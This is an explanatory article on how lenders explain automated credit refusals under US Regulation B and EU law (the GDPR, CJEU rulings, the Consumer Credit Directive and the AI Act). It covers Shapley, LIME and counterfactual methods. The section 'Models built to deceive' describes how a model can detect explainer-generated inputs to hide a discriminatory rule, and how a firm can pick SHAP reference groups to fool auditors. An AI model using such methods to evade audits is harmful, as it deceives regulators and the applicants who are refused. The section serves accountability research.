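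The lender has to give the principal reasons, and neither "you did not reach the qualifying score" nor a reference to internal policy counts as one. The insurer that rejected the claims handler could truthfully answer that her score was below the cut-off, but a lender that gave this as its reason in a notice would break the law.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If the age of her car counted heavily against her, for example, the notice must include it. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

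The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly. It also doesn't have to tell her what change in her data would have led to approval (a counterfactual explanation).

Regulation B includes sample forms that lenders can copy. The best known has a checklist with entries such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Length of employment", and a blank line for anything else. Under the instructions, ticking the closest entry is not enough if the lender used a different factor. Lenders that relied on a credit score must also disclose the key factors behind it under a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but according to the CFPB's commentary, this does not replace the reasons for the refusal.

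### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB twice explained how these duties apply to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if they use machine learning, and that not understanding their own model is no defense. In Circular 2023-03, it addressed the checklist. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

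The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The agency described the withdrawal in its notice as "not necessarily final", according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), but the CFPB has not reinstated either circular.

The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars interpreted rules that are still in force. Regulation B has no exception for complicated models, and the warning about the closest entry on the checklist is in the instructions to the forms. A borrower's lawyer can still argue from those texts, but can no longer cite a current statement from the regulator that they cover machine learning.

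The duty to send notices also survived the CFPB's 2026 revision of Regulation B, which removed disparate impact from the regulation. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the revision, lists adverse action notices among the provisions left untouched.

### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

A lender with a scorecard still has to decide how to measure the points an applicant lost on each factor. Income might earn at most 35 points and credit history at most 60, so the factor with the lowest score is not necessarily the main problem. Under the commentary, the lender can compare the applicant with either of two groups. It can find the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

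Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 85. An applicant gets 20 points for credit use (how much of her available credit she has borrowed), 15 for the length of her credit history and 30 for income, a total of 65.

| | Credit use | Credit history | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 15 | 30 | 65 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 25 | 31 | 78 |
| Her shortfall against all applicants | 2 | 10 | 1 | 13 |
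| Average just above the pass mark | 32 | 23 | 33 | 88 |
| Her shortfall against those just above | 12 | 8 | 3 | 23 |

The applicant's main problem depends on whom she is compared with, and the same scorecard can produce two accurate answers. Among all applicants, her main problem is her short credit history, because most people who apply to this lender use a lot of credit, as she does. Most of those who barely passed don't, so her credit use is the main problem when she is compared with them.

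With three factors, the lender could list them all. But if the model has 40 factors and the notice has room for four, the choice of comparison group can determine which ones the applicant learns about. The CFPB accepts either comparison, and any other method that produces substantially similar results to one of them.

Shanklin and colleagues would choose the group near the pass mark. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, so the natural comparison is with people who were only just approved. This comparison also serves the notice's educational purpose better, since it shows what was good enough.

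Even then, fixing the principal reason may not get the applicant a loan. If she reduced her borrowing until she earned 32 points for credit use, like those who barely passed, her total would rise to 77, which is still a refusal. To reach 85, she would also need to close the gap in her credit history, which she can do only by waiting.

### Sharing out the risk when two facts interact

The calculation above works because each factor has its own points. Now suppose a lender's learned model predicts the risk of default from many facts, two of which are unfavorable for a particular applicant: high credit use and a short history. With everything else about him held fixed, the model gives these predictions:

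| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Low credit use | 5% | 7% |
| High credit use | 9% | 21% |

His predicted risk is 21 percent, 16 points above the 5 percent he would have with neither problem. High credit use alone adds 4 points and a short history alone adds 2. The other 10 points arise only from the combination, so the lender needs a rule for dividing them between the two.

The usual rule comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to share the earnings of a group among its members when some are worth more together than apart. Applied to a model, the method starts from the favorable case and adds the applicant's facts one at a time:

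- If high credit use comes first, it raises the risk from 5 to 9 percent, or 4 points. The short history then raises it from 9 to 21, or 12 points.
- If the short history comes first, it raises the risk from 5 to 7 percent, or 2 points. High credit use then raises it from 7 to 21, or 14 points.

Each fact's Shapley value is its average effect over the two orders. Credit use gets (4 + 14) / 2 = 9 points and history gets (12 + 2) / 2 = 7, which add up to 16. Each value equals the fact's separate effect plus half of the shared 10 points.

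With n facts, the same average for fact i can be written as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is a set of other facts already added, |S| is the number of facts in it, and v(S) is the model's prediction with those facts taken from the applicant and the rest from a reference. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i. For 20 facts there are more than two quintillion orders, but only about a million sets, and software takes further shortcuts. The most popular package, SHAP, dates from 2017.

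Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies certain reasonable conditions, such as that the shares add up to the total and members who contribute equally get equal shares. This makes the method attractive to lenders. Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo adapted it to adverse action notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They group related facts into factors an applicant would recognize, divide the difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among those factors, and report the ones with the largest shares. The bank later applied for a patent.

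But a fact's share of the responsibility can differ from how much changing that fact would help the applicant. In the example, lowering credit use alone would cut his risk from 21 to 7 percent, a drop of 14 points, although its share is 9. Lengthening his history alone would cut the risk by 12 points, although its share is 7. The shares understate both changes because each change would also remove the 10 points that the two facts produce together.

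Splitting a joint effect between two facts can leave an important fact off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with risk measured in log-odds, a scale on which many credit models add up their evidence. A short credit history and high credit use together raise the applicant's risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 units into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting either of the omitted facts would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would suggest checking it.

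Ranking facts by the effect of changing each one alone would not always solve the problem. Suppose a model adds a single penalty for a recent default, a recent bankruptcy, or both, and the applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either fact. Regulation B requires the lender to report the principal reasons, but does not define "principal" precisely enough to settle how to treat shared effects.

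### How much the comparison group matters

The Shapley method also needs a reference to compare the applicant with, and choosing one raises the same problem as the commentary's two groups. The Wells Fargo researchers used an excellent profile in their illustration, with each input set at a favorable 75th percentile. Comparing an applicant with that profile shows how she differs from a very good borrower, but those differences may not be why she missed the pass mark.

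*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much this matters. They simulated credit records for a population with known default risks, fitted a modern tree-based model to them and refused the riskiest 20 percent. They repeated this five times with fresh data and examined 400 refused applicants each time. They calculated Shapley values for six groups of facts, comparing each applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. In one version they picked those 50 at random, and in the other they picked the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant.

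Switching between the two comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32 percent of the refused applicants. Both groups were people near the pass mark, so both versions resemble the method that Shanklin and colleagues prefer. Replacing the fitted model with the true risks, while keeping the same 50 people, changed the leading reason for only about 7 percent. In this simulation, the lender's choice of comparison group affected the leading reason far more than the model's errors did.

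One applicant's main reason for refusal changed from late payments to credit use when the comparison group changed. She had a recent, serious late payment and had borrowed 53 percent of a credit limit of about $31,000. Among randomly chosen people who passed, average credit use was also 53 percent and only about half had any late payment, so late payments accounted for more than the whole gap between her and them, and credit use for none of it. The people most similar to her all had a late payment too, but their average credit use was 27 percent, so her credit use became the main reason in that comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov picked her because the change was unusually large.

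Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of her credit file was the second-largest factor against her in the random comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the simulated population so that, at high credit use, people with young files were safer. A lender reporting her two main reasons would have to mention the length of her credit history but not whether it was too long or too short, so she would almost certainly conclude that 24 years was too short.

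These borrowers are simulated, and real lenders might see more or fewer changes. But the simulation shows that a lender with an accurate model and exact Shapley values can still choose between different leading reasons for about a third of the people it refuses.

### When explanation methods disagree

Lenders can also choose between attribution methods. The main alternative to SHAP is LIME, which dates from 2016. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's scores for similar applicants, and uses the weights as the explanation.

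In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of data, including a set of German loans. The methods often gave different top features or ranked them differently, which the researchers called the "disagreement problem". Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had seen this in their own work. Many had no principled way to resolve it and went with the method they liked best or the result that matched their intuition.

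Recent studies of credit models have found the same problem. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used SHAP and LIME to rank a credit-risk model's inputs by overall importance. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but agreed only weakly on the order. LIME's most important input, whether the applicant owned a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. If a notice to one applicant had room for four reasons, a difference like that would decide whether home ownership appeared. However, these rankings were for the model as a whole, and eight shared inputs are too few to measure the agreement precisely.

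Refitting a model can also change the ranking. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models using data on credit card customers in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept roughly the same places, but those in the middle moved around a lot. The first reason in a notice may therefore be fairly stable, while the third and fourth depend on which of several similar models the lender deployed. The later reasons can still be faithful, since the lender has to explain only the model it used, but this dependence makes them poor advice for an applicant who plans to reapply after the lender's next update.

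Tests of which explanation is more faithful can also disagree. One common test keeps only the facts named in the explanation and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another removes those facts and checks whether the output changes. For the applicant with both a default and a bankruptcy, either of which triggers the penalty, an explanation naming only the default passes the first test because the default alone triggers the penalty. It fails the second because the bankruptcy still triggers the penalty when the default is removed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that whoever runs the test should justify those choices by the explanation's purpose.

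Disagreement between methods therefore doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. But the practical effect on a person refused a loan is similar, because the lender can choose the method, the reference and the grouping of facts, and the notice won't show that other choices were possible.

### Models built to deceive

A dishonest lender or vendor could fool the explanation methods as well as choose among them. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard, Emily Jia, Sameer Singh and Himabindu Lakkaraju showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods run the model on invented applicants, made by altering or mixing real people's data. Many of these applicants are implausible, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years at the same employer, so a program can learn to recognize them.

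The researchers built models that applied a discriminatory rule when the input looked like a real person and a harmless rule when it looked like something the explanation software had made up. In one experiment, with data on 1,000 German loans, the discriminatory rule used only the applicant's sex, and the harmless one used the size of the loan payments relative to income. The explanation software mostly received decisions made by the harmless rule. The deception worked very well against LIME and less well against SHAP.

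In 2023, Gabriel Laberge and colleagues showed that a firm could manipulate SHAP's explanations without tampering with the model. The firm could select the people in the comparison group so that a sensitive fact seemed less important, while the selection still looked random to an auditor running standard statistical checks. A lender under investigation has an obvious motive to do this, and Regulation B lets it choose the comparison group. A table of explanation methods in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still lists SHAP as manipulable, and LIME as unstable and open to "fairwashing", which means making a biased model look fair.

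These experiments show that the trick is possible, not that lenders use it. A two-part model would also be risky for a lender to keep, because anyone who obtained its code in a lawsuit could find the part that detects invented applicants. The trick hides only the reason for a refusal. The discriminatory rule still decides every real application, so an expert who compared the approval rates of men and women would see the difference, although an applicant who has only her own notice could not.

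### Testing the software that lenders buy

Most lenders that use these methods are trying to comply with the law, so it also matters how well the tools work when lenders use them honestly. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, and researchers at Stanford, including Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, published the most relevant test in 2022. They tested explanation software from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) as well as open-source tools. They built credit models of varying complexity, from logistic regressions (close relatives of the scorecard) to boosted trees and neural networks, and used the tools to identify what drove the refusals.

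The researchers could check a tool's answer by changing the inputs it had identified and seeing whether the predicted risk fell further than it did when they changed random inputs. Some tools did well on this test, even with the complex models. No tool was best at everything, and the results depended on both the underlying mathematics and how people set up and used the software.

This result is more encouraging for lenders than the disagreement studies might suggest. A good tool can find inputs that affect a complex model's output, which is the minimum that Regulation B requires. But several different lists could pass such a test for the same applicant, particularly when many inputs measure nearly the same thing, so passing doesn't show that a list contains the principal reasons. The companies had also volunteered, so the results may not hold for software that wasn't tested.

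### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that is right for 90 percent of applicants misleads the other 10 percent, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

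Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a scorecard or an additive model. An additive model has a separate curve for each input. It uses these curves to convert each of the applicant's values into points, then adds up the points. It can include an interaction between two inputs, but only as a separate, visible term. The lender then doesn't need LIME or SHAP to find out how the model reached its result, and anyone reading a two-part model like Slack's would see both parts.

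Reading a model can also expose mistakes before it harms anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* retells the standard example, which comes from medicine. In 2015, researchers examining an additive model of pneumonia deaths saw that it treated asthma as lowering the risk. Hospitals had treated patients with asthma so aggressively that fewer of them died, and the model had learned the lower death rate but not its cause. Similarly, a credit analyst could notice a curve that counted a 24-year credit history against people and decide whether to keep that curve.

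The main objection to simple models is that they predict less accurately, which Rudin calls largely a myth for data organized in meaningful columns, such as income and number of late payments. She argues that when many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. In 2018, the scoring company FICO released records of home equity borrowers and challenged researchers to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's group instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried, and FICO gave them an award.

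That result is encouraging, but it comes from an easy setting. The public version of the data has 10,000 records, half of them from borrowers who fell seriously behind. Sudjianto and Burakov note that this share reflects how FICO sampled the data, not a real portfolio. A large lender has millions of records and many more inputs, which give a complex model more patterns to find.

Broader comparisons have found some loss of accuracy from using readable models. In 2015, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight credit data sets. Several, including random forests (which combine many decision trees), predicted significantly better than logistic regression, the industry's standard. But a readable model can do better than standard logistic regression. In 2022, Elena Dumitrescu and colleagues extracted simple yes-or-no rules from very small decision trees and added them to a logistic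 regression. The resulting model was still readable and predicted about as well as a random forest.

A small loss of accuracy can be expensive for a large lender. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans of $10,000 a year, and switching to a readable model raises the default rate from 4.8 to 5.0 percent. Another 200 loans, worth $2 million in total, would default. The less accurate model would also refuse more applicants who would have repaid.

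Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if a readable model performs equally well. Rudin also suggested a milder rule that would make firms introducing a black box report how accurate the readable alternatives were. Either rule would put the burden of comparing models on the lender, which has the data to do it. Regulation B imposes neither rule and lets lenders use any model they can explain.

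Readable models would remove much of the doubt about whether a notice describes the model faithfully, but lenders would still have to choose a comparison group. The scorecard that gave the applicant 65 points had only three factors and no interactions, yet the lender could still lawfully give either credit history or credit use as the main reason, depending on the comparison group. The CFPB could remove that choice by requiring lenders to compare applicants with people who barely passed.

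## The Austrian phone contract: Europe's right to an explanation

In the European Union, the right to ask for reasons comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018. Regulation B covers only credit, but the GDPR also covers automated decisions in other areas, including hiring. It requires firms to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" and gives them no checklist of reasons to copy. Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase required. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on its meaning in a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

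### The refusal and the five years after it

A mobile operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer known in court papers as CK. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of its assessment. The firm appealed, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

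The firm gave CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had counted equally. The score showed that she had very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court that later took up the case, thought it highly likely that the firm's information was false.

A federal court ruled against the firm in October 2019. The ruling became final, but the firm disclosed nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused because it thought the firm had already done enough. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien considered the refusal beyond the city's powers, since an enforcement office must carry out a judgment and may not reconsider it.

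The Vienna court then had to write the enforcement order itself. Under Austrian law, the order must specify exactly what the firm has to do and set a daily penalty until it complies. "Meaningful information" is too vague for that, so the court asked a university professor what CK would need. The professor listed the personal data the firm used, the formula behind the score, the value the formula gave to each fact about her, and how far each fact could have varied without changing that value. If the formula used age, for example, CK would learn what her age had contributed and at which birthday the contribution changed. The firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the formula.

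### What counts as an explanation

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled CK to all of this. The CJEU held that she could require the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A firm isn't excused from giving one because its calculations are complicated.

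The judges reasoned that the right to an explanation is meant to help people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, as Article 22 of the GDPR allows. People can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

CK could hire someone to recalculate her score from the formula, though she might not understand the formula herself. She would understand a short explanation in plain language, but she would have to trust the firm that wrote it, and she had good reason not to. The judgment only partly resolves this problem. The firm must describe the procedure it "actually applied", so describing one it never used would break the law, but CK would still need a way to find out. The CJEU dealt more directly with the contradiction in her case. If the firm had prepared a different profile for the operator, CK was entitled to see that profile and to have the firm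 explain why it differed from the score it had shown her.

The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data about CK would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), said that people are entitled to an explanation of how the firm reached its decision about them. Less than two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the DSB (2025), issued a circular on what the ruling meant in practice. It set a high standard, under which a general description of how credit scoring works will probably not be enough.

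### Trade secrets

An Austrian statute generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow this, because a country can't decide in advance a question that requires weighing the interests in each case. A firm that claims secrecy must now hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the professor wanted.

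In the Houston case, the only remedy the judge could offer against SAS's secrecy was to stop the district from using the scores. European judges can read the secret formula, have an expert test it on other people's scores and find out whether the firm told the truth, even if the applicant never sees the formula. The protection depends on whether the judge or regulator actually does this.

The Vienna court does not appear to have published a ruling since the case returned to it. The CJEU gave its answer more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce, and few people would pursue a phone contract worth €10 a month for that long.

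### When the score itself is the decision

CK demanded an explanation from the scoring firm, although the operator had turned her down. A 2023 CJEU judgment about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, explains why the scoring firm may have to give one. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the bureau how it had assessed her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

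The CJEU held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision by producing a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The CJEU was concerned that if only the lender made a decision, the lender would owe an explanation it couldn't give, and the bureau, which had the information, wouldn't have to provide it.

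Article 22 generally forbids decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the judgment, if the score is the decision, the bureau needs one of these exceptions too. In a 2025 Austrian case, a scoring firm had no such exception. The decision, released by the privacy group noyb (2025), barred the firm from calculating the complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without consent. It rejected a request for a similar ban on the energy supplier that had used the score, although it found that the supplier had failed to explain the logic involved.

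Applicants still have to show that the score influenced a decision, and courts differ on how they can do so. In Germany, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) made this easier. If a company pays for a bureau's services, the court presumes that the score strongly influenced the company's decision unless the bureau proves otherwise.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took a stricter approach in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. It used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by installments or on invoice, and a poor score could trigger an automatic refusal. A lower court ruled that this possibility entitled him to an explanation from the credit bureau. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had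 made a particular decision about him.

The Austrian rule reopens part of the gap that the SCHUFA judgment was meant to close. A customer who sees only that a website doesn't offer payment by invoice may not know that a score was the reason, yet the bureau doesn't have to explain the score until someone establishes that it was. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports another request for a ruling on automated credit scoring under Article 22, so the CJEU may have to return to the subject.

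The SCHUFA reasoning could also apply to hiring, since the GDPR's preamble mentions automated recruiting alongside online credit applications. But while a credit bureau gathers its own data and sells scores to many lenders, a hiring vendor that scores applicants only on an employer's instructions may count as a "processor", the GDPR's term for a firm that handles data on another's behalf. The employer would then have to provide the explanation. If a recruiter reads every application and decides independently of the score, there may be no automated decision to explain.

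### Other European rights to an explanation

Two newer laws add rights of their own. The table compares them with the GDPR.

| Provision | When it applies | Who must answer | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | The firm that made the decision, which may be the scoring firm | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences |
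| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The same decisions, if they rely on the exception for contracts or consent | The same firm | Human intervention, a chance to state a view and a way to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The lender | An explanation, a chance to state a view and a review of the assessment |
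| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with serious effects the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since November 20, 2026, through the national laws that implement it. It goes further than the GDPR in requiring the lender to give an explanation even if an employee made the final decision. But the duty falls on the lender, which may know little about how a bureau calculated the score. The directive probably wouldn't have helped CK, because its definition of credit excludes contracts under which a customer pays for a continuing service in installments, as with an ordinary phone plan.

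*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and the Consumer Credit Directive provides one for loans. Article 86 may matter more for hiring, where recruiters often make the final choice from a ranked list, so the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions may not apply.

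The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. It was originally August 2, 2026, but days before then an amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reported in July. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those duties, so it appears to have started on time. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying them are in the postponed chapter, so a company could plausibly argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

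Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting its general ban on automated decisions as a list of conditions under which they are allowed. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make it easier for lenders to justify full automation. The pending proposal would also let firms refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. This could hurt applicants in countries such as Germany and Austria, where an access request may be the best way to get evidence because there is nothing like American discovery.

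### Whether a counterfactual helps someone contest a decision

In CK's case, a counterfactual explanation might have been "with €300 more income a month, you would have got the contract". Software usually looks for the smallest change that would produce a different decision. If d̂(x) is the model's decision for an applicant with data x, the software searches for the x′ closest to x for which d̂(x′) ≠ d̂(x). Someone has to decide what "closest" means, for instance whether a year at the same address is a bigger change than €100 of income, and this choice affects which explanation the software gives.

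Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularized counterfactual explanations in 2017. They presented them partly as a way to give people useful information under the GDPR without explaining a model's internal workings. Counterfactuals are easy to produce, work with any model, and can be understood without training in statistics. The three also thought counterfactuals would help people contest decisions.

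Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more pessimistic about using these explanations to contest a decision. They distinguish contesting from recourse, which means finding out how to get a better result next time. Someone who wants recourse can accept the refusal as correct, but someone who contests it wants the firm to revoke it and so needs evidence that something went wrong. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned an interview can look for an internship, but has no reason yet to think that the employer made a mistake.

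A counterfactual can even direct attention away from a mistake. Suppose a credit bureau has put a stranger's unpaid bill in CK's file. The software looks for the smallest change that would reverse the result and reports that €300 more income would have been enough. This is true, but she can't learn about the bill from it. For this kind of reason, Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or calculation.

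They propose letting applicants choose the changes themselves and query the model a limited number of times. CK could then ask what would have happened without the unpaid bill. She would first have to know that the bill was in her file, but the GDPR separately gives her access to her own data. The CJEU's suggestion about variations in the data is compatible with this approach, since it does not limit the explanation to the one change that a firm's software selects.

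### How an explanation can show an error near the applicant

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue more formally, in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, that standard explanations can't justify overturning a decision. They judge a decision by the lender's own standards, because most disputes are settled by negotiation without reaching court. A lender should accept a correction based on standards it already accepts.

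A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who they are, so it sets a minimum probability of repayment, τ. Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment among people with the applicant's characteristics x. Given x, the correct decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ and otherwise refuse her. But the lender compares τ with p̂(x̃), where p̂ is the model's estimate of p and x̃ is the applicant's data in the lender's records. A refusal can therefore be wrong because of errors in the model or in the records.

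A refusal can also be wrong in another sense, if the applicant would have repaid. Some people who are unlikely to repay do repay, so this can happen even when the refusal was correct on the facts the lender had.

An explanation seems to expose an error when it conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and found a refused applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. The model would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for 38 more. That looks absurd, because a slightly larger loan should not be easier to get, and two nearly identical applications should get the same answer. The example is extreme, because the researchers chose the refused applicant whose application needed the smallest change to be approved, and the model was a decision tree that they had let grow without limit. The tree was right 68 percent of the time,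 while calling everyone in the data a good risk would be right about 70 percent of the time.

If the two applications deserved the same answer, the conflict shows that the model was wrong either to refuse the one at 1,344 or to approve the one at 1,382. If the approval was wrong, the applicant has found an error that benefited someone else.

A simplified version of their counterexample shows how this can happen. Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 describes each applicant and is also the true probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong and estimates the probability as 2x for applicants below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly refused. Someone at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved. The counterfactual reveals that the model treats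 two similar people differently, but the applicant at 0.20 has no claim to a loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods. LIME, an attribution method, can show that a model's estimates move in the wrong direction, for example by rising with the size of the loan. But an estimate can be wrong and still fall on the right side of the cut-off. Anchors finds a few facts that nearly guarantee the model's decision, whatever the other facts are. If those few facts are poor grounds for a refusal, the model is probably deciding some similar cases wrongly, but it may have decided the applicant's own case correctly.

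These results depend on the assumption that common sense about lending is right, and it often isn't. They also cover only some explanation methods. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other methods to have the same limits but have not proved it.

### Evidence that can overturn the decision itself

An applicant has the clearest case when the lender used wrong data about her. If she can prove that the unpaid bill belongs to someone else, and the model approves her once the lender removes it, the refusal was wrong by the lender's own method. The lender could object only by claiming that its model is unreliable, which would be hard to defend while it still uses the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that applicants be able to see the data used about them and run the model on alternative inputs. Huang and Grote recommend much the same.

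An applicant can also produce relevant facts that were not among the model's inputs. If a program flags a student for cheating, she might show her professor her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A borrower with irregular income might show a signed contract for next year's work. Freiesleben and colleagues rely here on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. Unlike someone who complains about wrong data, an applicant who raises this objection accepts that the model handled its inputs correctly. The objection is harder to settle because the model has no input for the new fact and cannot calculate what difference it should make. The applicant has to persuade someone at the lender, who must judge that instead.

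Their third kind of evidence is that equally good models give different decisions on the applicant, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A model's final form depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the fitting process. A lender could repeat the process with different choices and get many models that are about equally accurate overall but give different decisions in some cases.

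Suppose a lender fits 100 such models, and 60 refuse an applicant while 40 approve her. If she should have been approved, 60 of them are wrong about her, and if she should have been refused, 40 are. A model picked at random from the set therefore has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her. In general,

P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse).

This is a strong argument that the decision was arbitrary, but a weaker one that it was wrong. The lower bound can never exceed 50 percent, and in this example 60 of the 100 models refuse her. The applicant would have a better case if the lender's model refused her while 90 of the others approved, because the lender would have to explain why it relied on the exception. Even if all 100 models agreed on a refusal, it could still be wrong, because they might all have learned from the same biased records.

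Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people access to all three kinds of evidence already. Their case is good for wrong data, which people have an explicit right to see and correct. It is fairly good for neglected facts, because Article 22 lets people state their views, although it does not say how seriously the firm must take them. The legal basis is weakest for predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues rely partly on the GDPR's preamble, which calls on firms to minimize the risk of errors. But the CJEU defined the right as an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the lender never applied the other 99 models.

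The proposals from Freiesleben and colleagues would also cost money. A lender would have to fit and check many models, employ people to consider new evidence, and answer queries when the answers might reveal commercial secrets. The researchers reply that a lender unable to support challenges to its decisions should perhaps not automate them.

### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

Górski rejects technical explanations for a different reason. They describe how a model reached its result, but a refused borrower also needs to know whether the lender was entitled to decide that way. If she learns that her age, 55, contributed 40 percent toward the refusal, she still doesn't know whether the lender may hold her age against her. Górski fears that firms will formally comply by giving explanations borrowers can't use, and wants firms to justify their decisions by legal and social standards as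 well.

The Consumer Credit Directive sets a standard for such a justification. Lenders must base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may use only what is necessary and proportionate. A lender that used data about someone's friends on a social network would have to justify using it, even if the lender could accurately report how the data affected the score.

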